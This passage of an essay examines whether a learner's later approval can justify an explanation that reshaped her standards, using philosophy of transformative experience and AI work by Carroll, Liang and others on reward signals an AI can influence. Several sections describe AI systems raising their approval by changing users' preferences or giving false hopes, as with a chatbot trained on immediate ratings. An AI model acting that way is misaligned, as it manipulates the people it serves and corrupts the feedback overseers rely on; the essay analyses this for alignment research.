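These results come from giving the later self the same weight regardless of how she came to exist. An explainer can then succeed by making the learner easy to please. In the first adoption case, the future parent's 128 is so high that the present self would need about 97% of the weight to reverse the decision. That may be reasonable when the 128 comes from love for a child, but it would be less reasonable if it came from a course that taught people to be delighted with it.

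One possible answer for Pettigrew, among several, is that his formula lets the weights vary with the outcome, so Mara after S could count for less than Mara after T. If Mara after T had a weight of 0.5 and Mara after S only 0.2, T would beat S by 6.5 to 5.8. But the earlier Mara needs a reason to set the weights like that. Pettigrew says she may give no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, and less weight to a self she can hardly recognise as her own. The values of Mara after S aren't abhorrent, and the earlier Mara would find her at least as recognisable as Mara after T.

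He could also say that a rating of 9 doesn't reflect only values. If Mara gives S a 9 because she believes large effects show that a drug works, part of the 9 rests on a false belief, and his theory averages only values. I think this would be his best answer if the earlier Mara knew the belief was false. She doesn't, so the answer might remove S's lead but wouldn't put T ahead.

The comparison between a 9 and an 8 is also open to challenge. Paul (2022) doubts that anyone can make such comparisons between selves with very different preferences, while Pettigrew thinks their values can be put on a common scale. Suppose S has made Mara a more generous marker, so that her 9 after S is equivalent to a 7 after T. T would then beat S at every $a$ below 1, and would win outright if $a$ were below two thirds. Nobody has shown how to tell from the ratings whether her marking has changed in this way.

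Pettigrew gives a different answer when he discusses people who haven't yet settled what they want. He thinks a government shouldn't push such people towards values it has chosen, for the same reason that it shouldn't put party propaganda in schools, and he suggests that the objection may extend to anyone with great power over a person's life. He objects less to a nudge towards values that the person would have settled on herself, given the chance to consider them. This distinction could separate T from S. With enough time and all the arguments, Mara would probably come to care about dropouts, and she probably wouldn't decide to judge trials by effect size alone. But the table doesn't include this better-informed Mara, and the explainer would need a way to find out what she would think.

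### Working towards a value

A better standard can leave a learner less satisfied. In an example from Pettigrew's book, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the novel a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, by which the novel would have been good, and wish she had written it. She will regret either choice, so her approval afterwards can't settle whether she should write it, though she might still want the higher standards.

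Agnes Callard (2018) explains how a person can reasonably seek a standard she doesn't hold yet, and trust the later self who holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects that Paul's appeal to discovery gives no way of valuing one discovery above another. In Callard's account, people often work towards a value before they can fully appreciate it. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur doesn't yet know what to notice in a sip. She has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of what is good about wine, but this is enough to make it rational for her to start learning. Callard calls such provisional reasons proleptic. She thinks that even parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, because many people spend a long time considering and preparing for it.

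Mara could approach trials in this spirit. She suspects that she is too easily fooled by impressive numbers, so she signs up for a course, though she can't say what it will teach her. If the course goes well, she will come to see clearly what she had only sensed. Her earlier self has no reason to resent this change because, unlike the young Russian, she hoped to become someone who knew better.

A recruit to a cult could tell the same story. He went to his first meeting with a vague feeling that something was missing from his life. The older members told him he would understand later. After a year, he says he finally sees what he had been looking for, and he pities his earlier self, who nearly stayed at home.

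Callard could reply that an aspirant does much of the work herself and can compare what she is learning with what other people think, whereas a cult discourages questions and cuts its members off from their friends. These differences are real, but they are a matter of degree. Some cult members work very hard on themselves, and a strict music teacher may expect years of obedience before allowing a pupil an opinion. The differences also concern how the person learned, so her own sense of having understood is little evidence about them.

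The earlier self's aim is a better check on the explanation if it was definite enough for the later self to fail at it. Mara wanted to be able to tell whether drugs work. If the drugs that pass S keep turning out to be useless, S hasn't met that aim, however much the later Mara admires it. The wine drinker can check less, though she can at least find out whether she can tell two wines apart. The recruit wanted his life to have meaning, and almost nothing that happens to him could show that he hasn't found it.

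The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big changes gradually and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This is sensible when possible, but cults also recruit gradually, with a dinner and then a weekend away, and a way out only helps someone who might still want to leave.

### Better off, as judged by which self?

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that Sunstein and Thaler's test for nudges has no single answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that considering people's welfare may settle such cases, though there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

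*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an exchange with the economist Robert Sugden in which Sunstein had already reached a similar position. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. Thomas agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but decides against it if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. Sunstein thinks Thomas will be content in either case, and draws the same conclusion as he did about Mary's health plan.

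Sugden objects that Thomas's contentment may not last. Just before the operation, he might look at a medical website that presents the risks the other way round, and wish he had chosen differently. The test therefore needs a rule for choosing among his judgments, including those he makes after the nudge. Sugden thinks this is why Thaler and Sunstein needed to assume that people have underlying preferences, which they would reveal if fully informed and free from error. He doubts that psychology supports this assumption.

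This objection is strong in Thomas's case, since his approval depends on what he read last, but weaker in Mara's. If she looks at a website that recommends T, she will judge T by S and rate it 3. Her later judgment is more stable than his, but that is because she learned from S to dismiss the alternative.

The learner may still approve of the explanation even after she is told how the explainer influenced her. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns about the government's methods, he is glad it used them. The nudge passes the test, but it seems incompatible with his autonomy. Asking him which preferences he wants to have wouldn't help, because those may have changed too, and he may now want to be someone who puts his child first. Similarly, after hearing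 S, Mara could learn that the seller taught it to her to sell her the drug, and still thank him.

For T and S, measuring welfare directly, as Sunstein recommends, could work fairly well. A researcher could teach each method to a large group of patients and count how many in each group then bought useless drugs. Both groups want drugs that work, so they share at least that measure. It would be harder to assess the doctor who persuaded Mara to care more about side effects than about extra years. The explanation might look harmful if the researcher counted years of life, but helpful if she counted days without side effects. Mara would have chosen to count years before she heard the explanation, and days without side effects afterward.

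## Whether later endorsement can justify the explanation

Parents make children practise the piano and stay away from the river, often over the children's objections, and expect them to be glad of it one day. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that this expectation helps to justify what the parents do. He described their interference as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that it was wise. Later philosophers called the child's eventual agreement "subsequent consent".

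As Chwang (2009) recounts in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Dworkin never followed up the suggestion, but Rosemary Carter developed it in 1977. She treats freedom from interference as a right that people can give up by consenting, either before the interference or after it. Afterwards, it is enough that they would consent if asked or if given a relevant piece of information, even if they never say so.

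On this view, an explainer who gives Mara S seems to have done nothing wrong. She didn't ask for S, but she now rates it 9 and would happily agree to having heard it. Carter's last condition could excuse even more. Carter presumably had plain facts in mind, such as that a bridge was unsafe. But if an explanation counts as relevant information, an explainer could defend almost any lesson by pointing to a second lesson that would make Mara approve of the first.

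### Interventions that produce their own approval

Later consent can't make an intervention right, because if it did, brainwashing would become more acceptable as it became more effective. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who stops people in the street and brainwashes them into consenting afterwards to whatever he has done to them. If later consent were enough, he would have done nothing wrong, since all his victims consent, while a clumsier scientist would be at fault because his victims recover and complain.

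*Self-justifying paternalism* (Archard 1993) gives such cases their name. The objection also applies to Dworkin's wager, because a parent who can decide what the child will later think isn't taking a risk. The problem extends beyond mad scientists. Chwang notes that members of religious cults restrict their children and also teach them the values that will later lead them to approve of the restrictions. Ordinary parents do this too. A child brought up to value hard work will probably be grateful that someone made her work hard. S works in the same way on a smaller scale.

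### Chwang's defence

Chwang thinks philosophers gave up on subsequent consent too quickly. He argues that each objection to it applies equally to consent given in advance, which everyone accepts can make an action permissible. Some critics say, for instance, that people remember their schooldays as better than they were. He answers that people are also too optimistic about the future, and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks.

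Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In an example from Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks a man out, making him miss a plane that later explodes. The man is glad he missed the plane, but he can still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. To Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and someone can do this without having wanted it.

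Mara's ratings therefore measure how glad she is to have learned something, not whether she consented to how she was taught. If a stranger locked her in a lecture hall until she had learned T, she might rate T at 8 and still object to being locked in. A system trained on her ratings would learn that she was glad but not that she objected. But this distinction doesn't help with S, because after S Mara is glad of the lesson and doesn't mind how she got it.

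Chwang has two replies to the brainwashing objection. The first is that a victim who held a different view beforehand has changed his mind, and any sensible rule for people who change their minds will give more weight to what he thought before the brainwashing. Chwang admits that this doesn't cover children, who may never have had an earlier view. His second reply, which does cover them, is that consent produced by brainwashing doesn't count because brainwashing bypasses a person's rational processes. Consent given in advance can fail in the same way. If a surgeon brainwashes a patient today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, the agreement is worthless, but nobody concludes from this that agreeing to operations never matters.

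Subsequent consent can sometimes count, as in John Stuart Mill's example of an officer who sees someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and pulls him back. The pedestrian will almost certainly not mind once he hears about the bridge. He already wanted to stay alive, so being grabbed didn't give him that wish.

The comparison with advance consent is weaker when the intervention is an explanation. An operation can't cause the consent a patient gives before it, so a surgeon would have to do something else to corrupt that consent, and an investigator could look for it. But a learner who consents to an explanation afterwards has already heard it, and if it taught her how to judge such things, it very probably influenced her consent.

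Chwang's test for brainwashing also fails to rule out S, because the lesson doesn't bypass Mara's rational processes. She listens to the seller, follows his reasoning and applies the rule correctly to new trials. Chwang says he leaves the difference between good and bad causes of consent "nebulous", and that someone will eventually have to work it out.

Another of Chwang's replies makes the problem worse. VanDeVeer objected that lightning might strike someone before she could consent, so whether the intervention was right would depend on luck. Chwang answers that we could judge people by what they had good reason to expect, as we do when forged papers convince a surgeon that a patient has agreed. But suppose a teacher expects 80% of his pupils to approve of T, because it is hard work and some will resent it, while the seller has tested S and expects 95% to approve. By that standard, the seller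 has the better justification because he is better at producing approval.

Someone may also clearly refuse something and still be expected to consent to it later. Chwang considers a man who ignores women's refusals because he has good reason to think they won't mind afterwards. He replies that in sexual matters a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time, whether before or after. But refusals surely carry some weight in other matters too. Most of the Germans in the study of deliberate ignorance didn't want to know when their partner would die. A doctor who told one of them anyway would owe her an apology, even if she came to terms with it within a year.

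Later approval may not be necessary either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes a case in which the man on the bridge condemns the officer who stopped him, and argues that this doesn't make the interference wrong. The officer was justified because the man didn't know about the danger and there was no time to tell him. If the man later thanks him, that is good evidence that he hadn't wanted to take the risk, but the justification doesn't depend on it.

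### What makes a lesson a good one

Richmond (1998), in *Paternalism and Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion about bringing up children. She asks whether later consent is enough to justify interfering with someone for their own good, and finds that other factors provide the justification. She argues that these factors are educational, so one has to judge particular cases on educational grounds.

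This seems right about most schooling. If someone asks whether a teacher should have made a reluctant class learn fractions, it would be better to start by finding out whether the pupils can now divide a recipe by three, notice when they have made a mistake, and go on to algebra than by asking whether they are grateful as adults. Whether a former pupil benefited depends on whether she can do these things, not on whether she enjoyed the lessons.

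T does well by these measures. It gives Mara questions she can ask about any trial, including trials that T's author would prefer her not to examine. It may also help her find fault with T itself, because once she has learned to ask which patients are missing from a trial, she can also ask which trials are missing from T's record. S lets her reach a verdict quickly but gives her no way to discover that it is wrong.

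But people disagree about what counts as education. The discussion under *How much can value learning be disentangled* mentions religious groups that regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Its author, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, concludes only that we use some of our own values to tell education from indoctrination, not that the two are the same. The seller could likewise say that S is excellent education for busy people. Richmond's argument makes progress by moving the dispute away from Mara's gratitude, but somebody still has to explain why T teaches her more.

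### Whether the move was a gain

The philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to do this without first agreeing on what a good trial is. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), he answers sceptics who think reason can't settle moral disputes. They usually ask for criteria, meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. Taylor agrees that such criteria are often missing, but thinks we can still compare two views by looking at the move from one to the other. The move is a gain if the second view can explain the first's difficulties and the first can't explain the second's.

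He takes both the idea and a physics example from Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon, and they spent a long time looking for the missing mover. On the theories that replaced theirs, a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. This explains both the cannonball's motion and why the search for a mover kept failing. Nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which a physicist starts with the newer theory and learns something by going back to Aristotle.

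Suppose Mara learns S and uses it for several years. The drugs she chooses using S keep disappointing her, and she keeps blaming bad luck. When she hears T, she sees that the trials had left out the patients who felt worse. T also explains that S seemed sensible because a drug that works very well should produce a large effect.

Now suppose she starts with T and then hears S. If the trials that pass T's checks usually hold up, S can't explain why, because it doesn't cover how researchers assigned or counted their patients. It also can't show her what mistake she was making when she asked about dropouts. So only the move from S to T is a gain. This is a much better argument for T than anything in the table of ratings, where S leads 9 to 8.

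Mara after S might answer that dropouts don't matter by her standard, so T's successes don't matter either. Taylor discusses a similar reply. Before Galileo, scholars wanted science to show people their proper place in the order of the universe, and by that standard better machines prove nothing. But they also knew that one way to understand something is to be able to find your way around it, as a mechanic does with an engine. They thought this lower kind of knowledge would never achieve much, so they couldn't explain its later success. Similarly, Mara learned S because she wanted drugs that work, so even after S she can't ignore a method that keeps finding them.

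The test has limits, some of which Taylor points out. It only compares methods, so it can show that T is better than S but not that T is the best method. The seller could take advantage of this. If Mara used to ignore the size of an effect, which does matter, he can truthfully say that S improved on what she had before. To catch him with the test, someone has to compare S with T, which he could have taught her instead.

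He could also extend S to explain why people believe T, much as conspiracy theories include a story about their critics. He might tell Mara that rival companies invented the fuss about dropouts to protect their old drugs. That would explain T's popularity but not its success, so a good record for T would still count against S. But Mara has no such record when the lesson ends. Taylor says that if defenders of the old and new sciences had argued on Olympus, before either science had produced any results, neither side could have won. Mara may be in much the same position for the first few years.

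Taylor thinks we can sometimes recognise that a new view is better than our old one without comparing their results, because we know that the change removed an error. In one of his examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. Once he sees that people can, he is sure that he loves her. He trusts his new view because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

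This is plausible for Joe but less so for another of Taylor's examples. Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. His parents tell a social worker that he feels cheated of what is due to him as the eldest. Later, Pete behaves better, describes his old feelings in the same way, and says he was wrong. Taylor treats this as moral growth, and it may well be. But Pete never held the belief openly, and his account of it is the one his parents gave before he changed. Perhaps they understood him, or perhaps he adopted their explanation and it now shapes how he remembers his anger. Either way, he would feel equally sure that he had overcome a confusion. The same is true of Mara, who thinks after S that she used to get lost in the small print.

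The test may not give an answer in the case of the doctor who persuaded Mara to care more about side effects than about extra years of life. The later Mara might say that she used to confuse wanting to live with being afraid to die. The earlier Mara might say that the later one was tired and that a sad story about another patient had upset her. Each can explain the other's view about equally well. Taylor accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, though he thinks we can find out which ones only by trying.

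### Changes that people direct themselves

In *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 essay series, Nora Ammann suggests instead judging a change in someone's values as legitimate or illegitimate by how it came about, whatever the new values are. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions.

Ammann's examples all involve people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he loves it, as one of Callard's aspirants might. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Since both end up loving the same music, the music can't be what makes Elsa's case troubling. Ammann thinks whether such a change is troubling depends on how far people directed it themselves, and whether they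 could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept playing him videos about it. Nobody forced him to watch, but he hadn't been looking for jazz, and such systems can be hard to stop using. Ammann considers his case unclear.

Mara's case after S looks most like Finley's. She could have left the lesson at any point, and nobody drugged her. But S makes her less likely to correct her course afterwards, while T leaves her better able to do so. Ammann's account helps to bring out this difference, but only if we look at what S and T teach as well as how Mara came to learn them. Ammann says her proposal is only a starting point and plans to test it on cases from parenting and education.

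*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, her summary for a 2023 workshop, describes two dangers from AI systems: they may change people's values illegitimately, or they may prevent legitimate changes. A system that screens job applicants using a firm's written criteria is an example of the second. A human recruiter might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the firm should have been looking for a quality nobody had written down. The system will reject that applicant, and the firm may never find out what it was missing.

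An explainer that chooses explanations by Mara's approval beforehand does something similar. It will always choose P, because P leaves her ratings unchanged. This would be safer than teaching her S, but if the explainer did this with every subject, she would keep for the rest of her life the standards she happened to have when she first used it.

Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes. It would normally forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone oppose war, because nobody would have had a chance to object or turn back. She thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. One can reasonably disagree with her about the button, but her position is easier to accept for an explainer that can change the views of millions of people in a similar way every day.

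### Whether one can separate explanation from manipulation

Ammann's account and Chwang's both assume that we can tell whether an influence left someone in charge of her own mind. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define this without using the person's values. He points out that an AI could manipulate someone while telling her the whole truth, by choosing the order in which she hears it. If Mara hears about the trial's large effect first and the dropouts an hour later, she may treat the dropouts as a detail. If she hears about the dropouts first, she may never take the effect seriously. The explainer has to choose some order, and a list of true statements doesn't show which order is fair.

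We also can't define manipulation as anything that changes people's values. Armstrong thinks that understanding more about the world tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He mostly welcomes these changes but can see why others would object. An AI that taught only science, with no wish to convert anyone, could still leave a village with fewer believers.

Some readers of his essay think he gives up too soon. One replies that he has shown only that simple definitions of manipulation fail, not that no definition exists. Another compares the problem to computer security, where it is usually safer to list what a program may do than everything it may not. By analogy, it might be easier to define a good explanation than every kind of manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is still looking for a definition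 that a capable AI couldn't get around.

Armstrong thinks there is no sharp boundary between explanation and manipulation, but that extreme manipulation is clearly different from explanation and that we could ban some practices outright. In the comments he adds that we need to know only part of what people value to draw the line.

Someone who knows only that Mara wants drugs that work can use Taylor's test to rank T above S. To decide whether the doctor manipulated her about side effects, they would need to know how she weighs comfort against time, which the doctor may have changed. So Armstrong's objection matters most when an explanation changes someone's ultimate aims, and much less when it changes how she pursues an aim she keeps.

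### Asking people whether a move was a gain

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect judgments of this kind from the public. Drawing partly on Taylor, they call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. This might be because the first clarifies what was important about the second, or balances it with other concerns.

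They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply and what they had paid attention to when making similar choices themselves. It then summarised what they cared about on a short card, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

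GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If most said yes, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. The resulting network had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small loop where following the links led back to the starting value. A typical participant took 15 minutes.

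In one of the links, a person stops trying to instil discipline in children and tries to ignite their curiosity instead. In the story, he realises that he wanted discipline for the sake of achievement, and that curiosity leads to achievement more reliably. Participants saw no such gain between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues would call that move a shift in focus, because the person has decided that something else matters. In Mara's case, going from S to T resembles the move from discipline to curiosity, while caring about side effects instead of extra years looks more like a shift in focus.

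The network can also combine people's judgments. If some say that A is wiser than B, and others that D is wiser than A, then the votes for A also lend some support to D. The researchers ranked the values this way, using the method Google developed for web pages. On the abortion question, the value that came up most often among women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people's judgments came in. When the researchers only counted votes, it fell slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

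After the study, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix describes this as 89% endorsing the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because a participant could accept the position as fair and still prefer their own value.

One published interview shows how a chatbot can influence the values it is supposed to record. A Christian participant who thought abortion was murder received a card instructing ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide its conversations with all users, which was odd because the study was about how a chatbot should answer the public. She objected again, then agreed to the card "only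 with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

Participants judged a change in someone else, so their approval didn't come from having gone through it, which is an advantage over asking Mara about S after she has learned it. But each story was also an explanation, and the researchers had told GPT-4 to make the change sound like a gain. They acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people in either direction. Taylor's test depends on the reverse story being less plausible. A stricter study would therefore have GPT-4 argue equally hard for going from curiosity to discipline, and show that story to other participants.

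This was an early study that didn't include training a model on the results. When Klingefjord and colleagues published it, they were training one on a larger network and didn't yet know whether people would prefer talking to it. They hope a far more capable AI could one day propose new values, and that people could check each step by judging whether it was a gain. If the same AI also wrote the stories, people would be checking its proposals using explanations it had chosen.

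## Earlier and later approval as training signals for AI

A developer who trains an AI system on people's approval has to turn that approval into a number, and so has to decide whose approval to measure. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding. They assumed that the developer knows how every possible version of a person would rate every action and how each action would change that person, which is far more than real developers know. They found that even under this assumption, each method either risked influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the AI often did nothing.

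### A reward function that the AI can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A fixed reward function $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which the AI's action can also change:

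$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. It can score any step, including steps the person went through in a different state of mind, so the developer has to choose which $\theta$ does the scoring. If $H$ is the number of steps the AI plans over, two of the options are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

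Initial reward scores every step as the person would have at the start, and final reward as she would at the end. When the AI gives only one explanation, initial reward is her approval before hearing it, and final reward is her approval after.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step if it shows them, and returns to his natural state if it does nothing. Bob in each state rates the AI's actions like this.

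| Who is rating | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI plans over three steps. The next table adds real-time reward, which scores each of the AI's actions by Bob's preferences at the time.

| What the AI does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
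|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing three times | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories three times | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points on the first step, while Bob still objects, and gains 100 on each of the next two. Over two steps it would break even, whereas doing nothing would earn 20, so the AI influences Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this.

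An AI trained on final reward doesn't need to plan ahead to gain from changing Bob's judgment. Even with a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because the AI's action also determines which Bob gives the rating. Natural Bob's rating of −100 isn't counted. RLHF resembles final reward in this respect.

If natural Bob gave a rating far below −100 to reflect how much he minded, the other Bob could raise his 100 in response, and neither would have any reason to stop.

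Real-time reward can also favour something that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Being influenced makes her rate everything 20 points higher, so she then rates inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after. But over three steps, an AI that influences her twice and then does nothing earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$, while one that does nothing throughout earns only 15, because its actions never raise her ratings.

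### Staying loyal to the earlier self

Initial reward protects natural Bob, but it would protect him just as well if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences. The AI would then keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. Parfit's young nobleman wanted this kind of protection for his ideals, but he chose which ones to protect.

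An AI that serves a person's earlier self can still have a reason to change that person, as Carroll and colleagues show by adapting another of Parfit's cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, because that satisfies the preferences he started with. It does this even though it changes his preferences and he rates his life at −10 per step from then on.

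Charlie's case is sillier but makes the mechanism easier to see. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his original wish will frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but now he is anxious and thinks two isn't enough.

Final reward does no better with Derek. Carroll and colleagues calculate that, to maximize it, the assistant should keep him writing until the last step and then stop, presumably because he then goes back to admiring poets and so approves of all the time he spent as a poet.

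An AI that serves a person's earlier preferences may also stop her from finding out that she likes something. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a human and a robot earn points for each finished dish, and the human enjoys some tasks more than others. Doing a task makes her like it more. Suppose she starts out caring only about delivering plates. A dish needs three onions but one plate, so she would enjoy the game more if she came to love fetching onions. A robot that maximizes real-time or final reward has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and fetches onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when fetching one would help them both score.

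Mara's explainer behaves in much the same way. It gives her P if trained on initial reward and S if trained on final reward. If she had already heard S somewhere else when the developer recorded her preferences, training on initial reward would make the explainer keep giving her S.

Real-time reward selects P for a single lesson. But suppose the explainer gives Mara one lesson a week, and her ratings for each kind stay the same unless a lesson changes them. Two weeks of P earn $6 + 6 = 12$, two weeks of T earn $5 + 8 = 13$, and two weeks of S earn $5 + 9 = 14$. So an explainer that plans two weeks ahead will start with S, even though she would have preferred P that week.

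### Requiring every self to agree

A developer could let the AI act only when no self would object, instead of choosing one self. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the average total reward $\pi$ would earn if a person in state $\theta$ rated every step.

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

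$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could reach}$$

From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy beats for some self without being worse for another.

This can work well when the selves disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think either career is better than staying stuck. The AI may therefore encourage either one.

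The rule allows only inaction in Bob's case, and the same is true in Derek's. Natural Bob objects to any policy that shows him conspiracy theories, while inaction always passes because the rule only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues say that if the rule leaves a system nothing useful to do, the developer should perhaps ask whether to build it. This advice is reasonable for conspiracy theories but less so for schools, because almost any good education produces somebody who might have preferred a different education.

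The rule allows P for Mara. The four versions of Mara rate P 6, 4, 5 and 6, and all of them rate no explanation 4. T fails because Mara after S gives it a 3, and S fails because Mara after T gives it a 2. P only just passes, because if Mara after T had given it a 3, the explainer would have had to say nothing.

The objection to T, the statistician's lesson, comes from a version of Mara who will exist only if the explainer teaches her S, the seller's lesson. If the explainer couldn't teach S, that version would be unreachable, and T would pass with ratings of 5, 8 and 5. So S can block T even if nobody ever teaches S. The problem gets worse as the explainer gets more persuasive, because an AI that could talk Mara into almost any view would have to satisfy versions of her with almost every view, including some who hate everything useful it might teach. The rule therefore restricts very persuasive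 systems most, which is good for safety, but it restricts them even if they would never use that power.

Carroll and colleagues consider four other objectives. The AI could score its actions by the preferences the person would have developed without it, but this still pushes Derek into poetry. It could maximise real-time reward while letting her preferences develop as they would have anyway, which in most of their examples means doing nothing. It could look only one step ahead. Finally, the developer could choose one state of mind and trust it throughout. For a single lesson, the AI gives Mara P under each of the first three. Of all eight objectives, only the last can lead to T, and only if the developer has already decided to trust Mara's judgment after T.

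### Judging after the consequences

Liang and colleagues move the judgment later with a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the observation that a customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly rating a forecast. She expects to enjoy her new television because the chatbot told her it had an 8K screen. The rating she gives at that point, and the one she would give with hindsight, correspond to

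$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is her state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what she then believes about the world, and $P$ is a forecast from a model without access to the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is how well things will go for her if the world is in state $s$ and she acts as $z$ leads her to. The chatbot can raise the left-hand value by giving her false hopes, because they change $b$. They don't change $P$, so they can only lower the value computed with $P$, by leading her to buy the wrong thing. The forecast can come from the AI itself and contain mistakes, as long as what the chatbot tells her can't affect those mistakes.

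The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, collecting 10,000 training comparisons from a simulated judge for each. The improvement from hindsight ratings extended beyond the task. Before training, a model averaged 0.44 on a set of tests for invented facts. After training only on shopping, it averaged 0.43 with immediate ratings and 0.50 with hindsight ratings.

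They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two chatbots. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again, out of 5.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the time | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
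| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and how well those people did, but they did find one for the other chatbot. Perhaps people's ratings contain useful information until a system learns to raise them without helping people more.

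The chatbots had little chance to change the participants' standards, because the experimenters told each participant what to look for.

Hindsight may not help if hearing the explanation changes the person judging it. Bob the conspiracy theorist knows exactly what the AI showed him and still rates it 100. Similarly, after hearing S, Mara could see a simulated repeat trial show almost no effect, blame that trial, and keep her rating of S at 9.

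The earlier Mara, however, only wanted a drug that worked, so she would have counted a simulated failure against S. A developer could therefore show the simulated outcomes to someone who hasn't heard the lesson. This should catch S, because both Maras want effective drugs. It would help much less with the doctor who persuaded Mara to care more about side effects, because the earlier and later Mara could watch the same simulated life and still disagree about whether it was good.

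### Judging before the consequences
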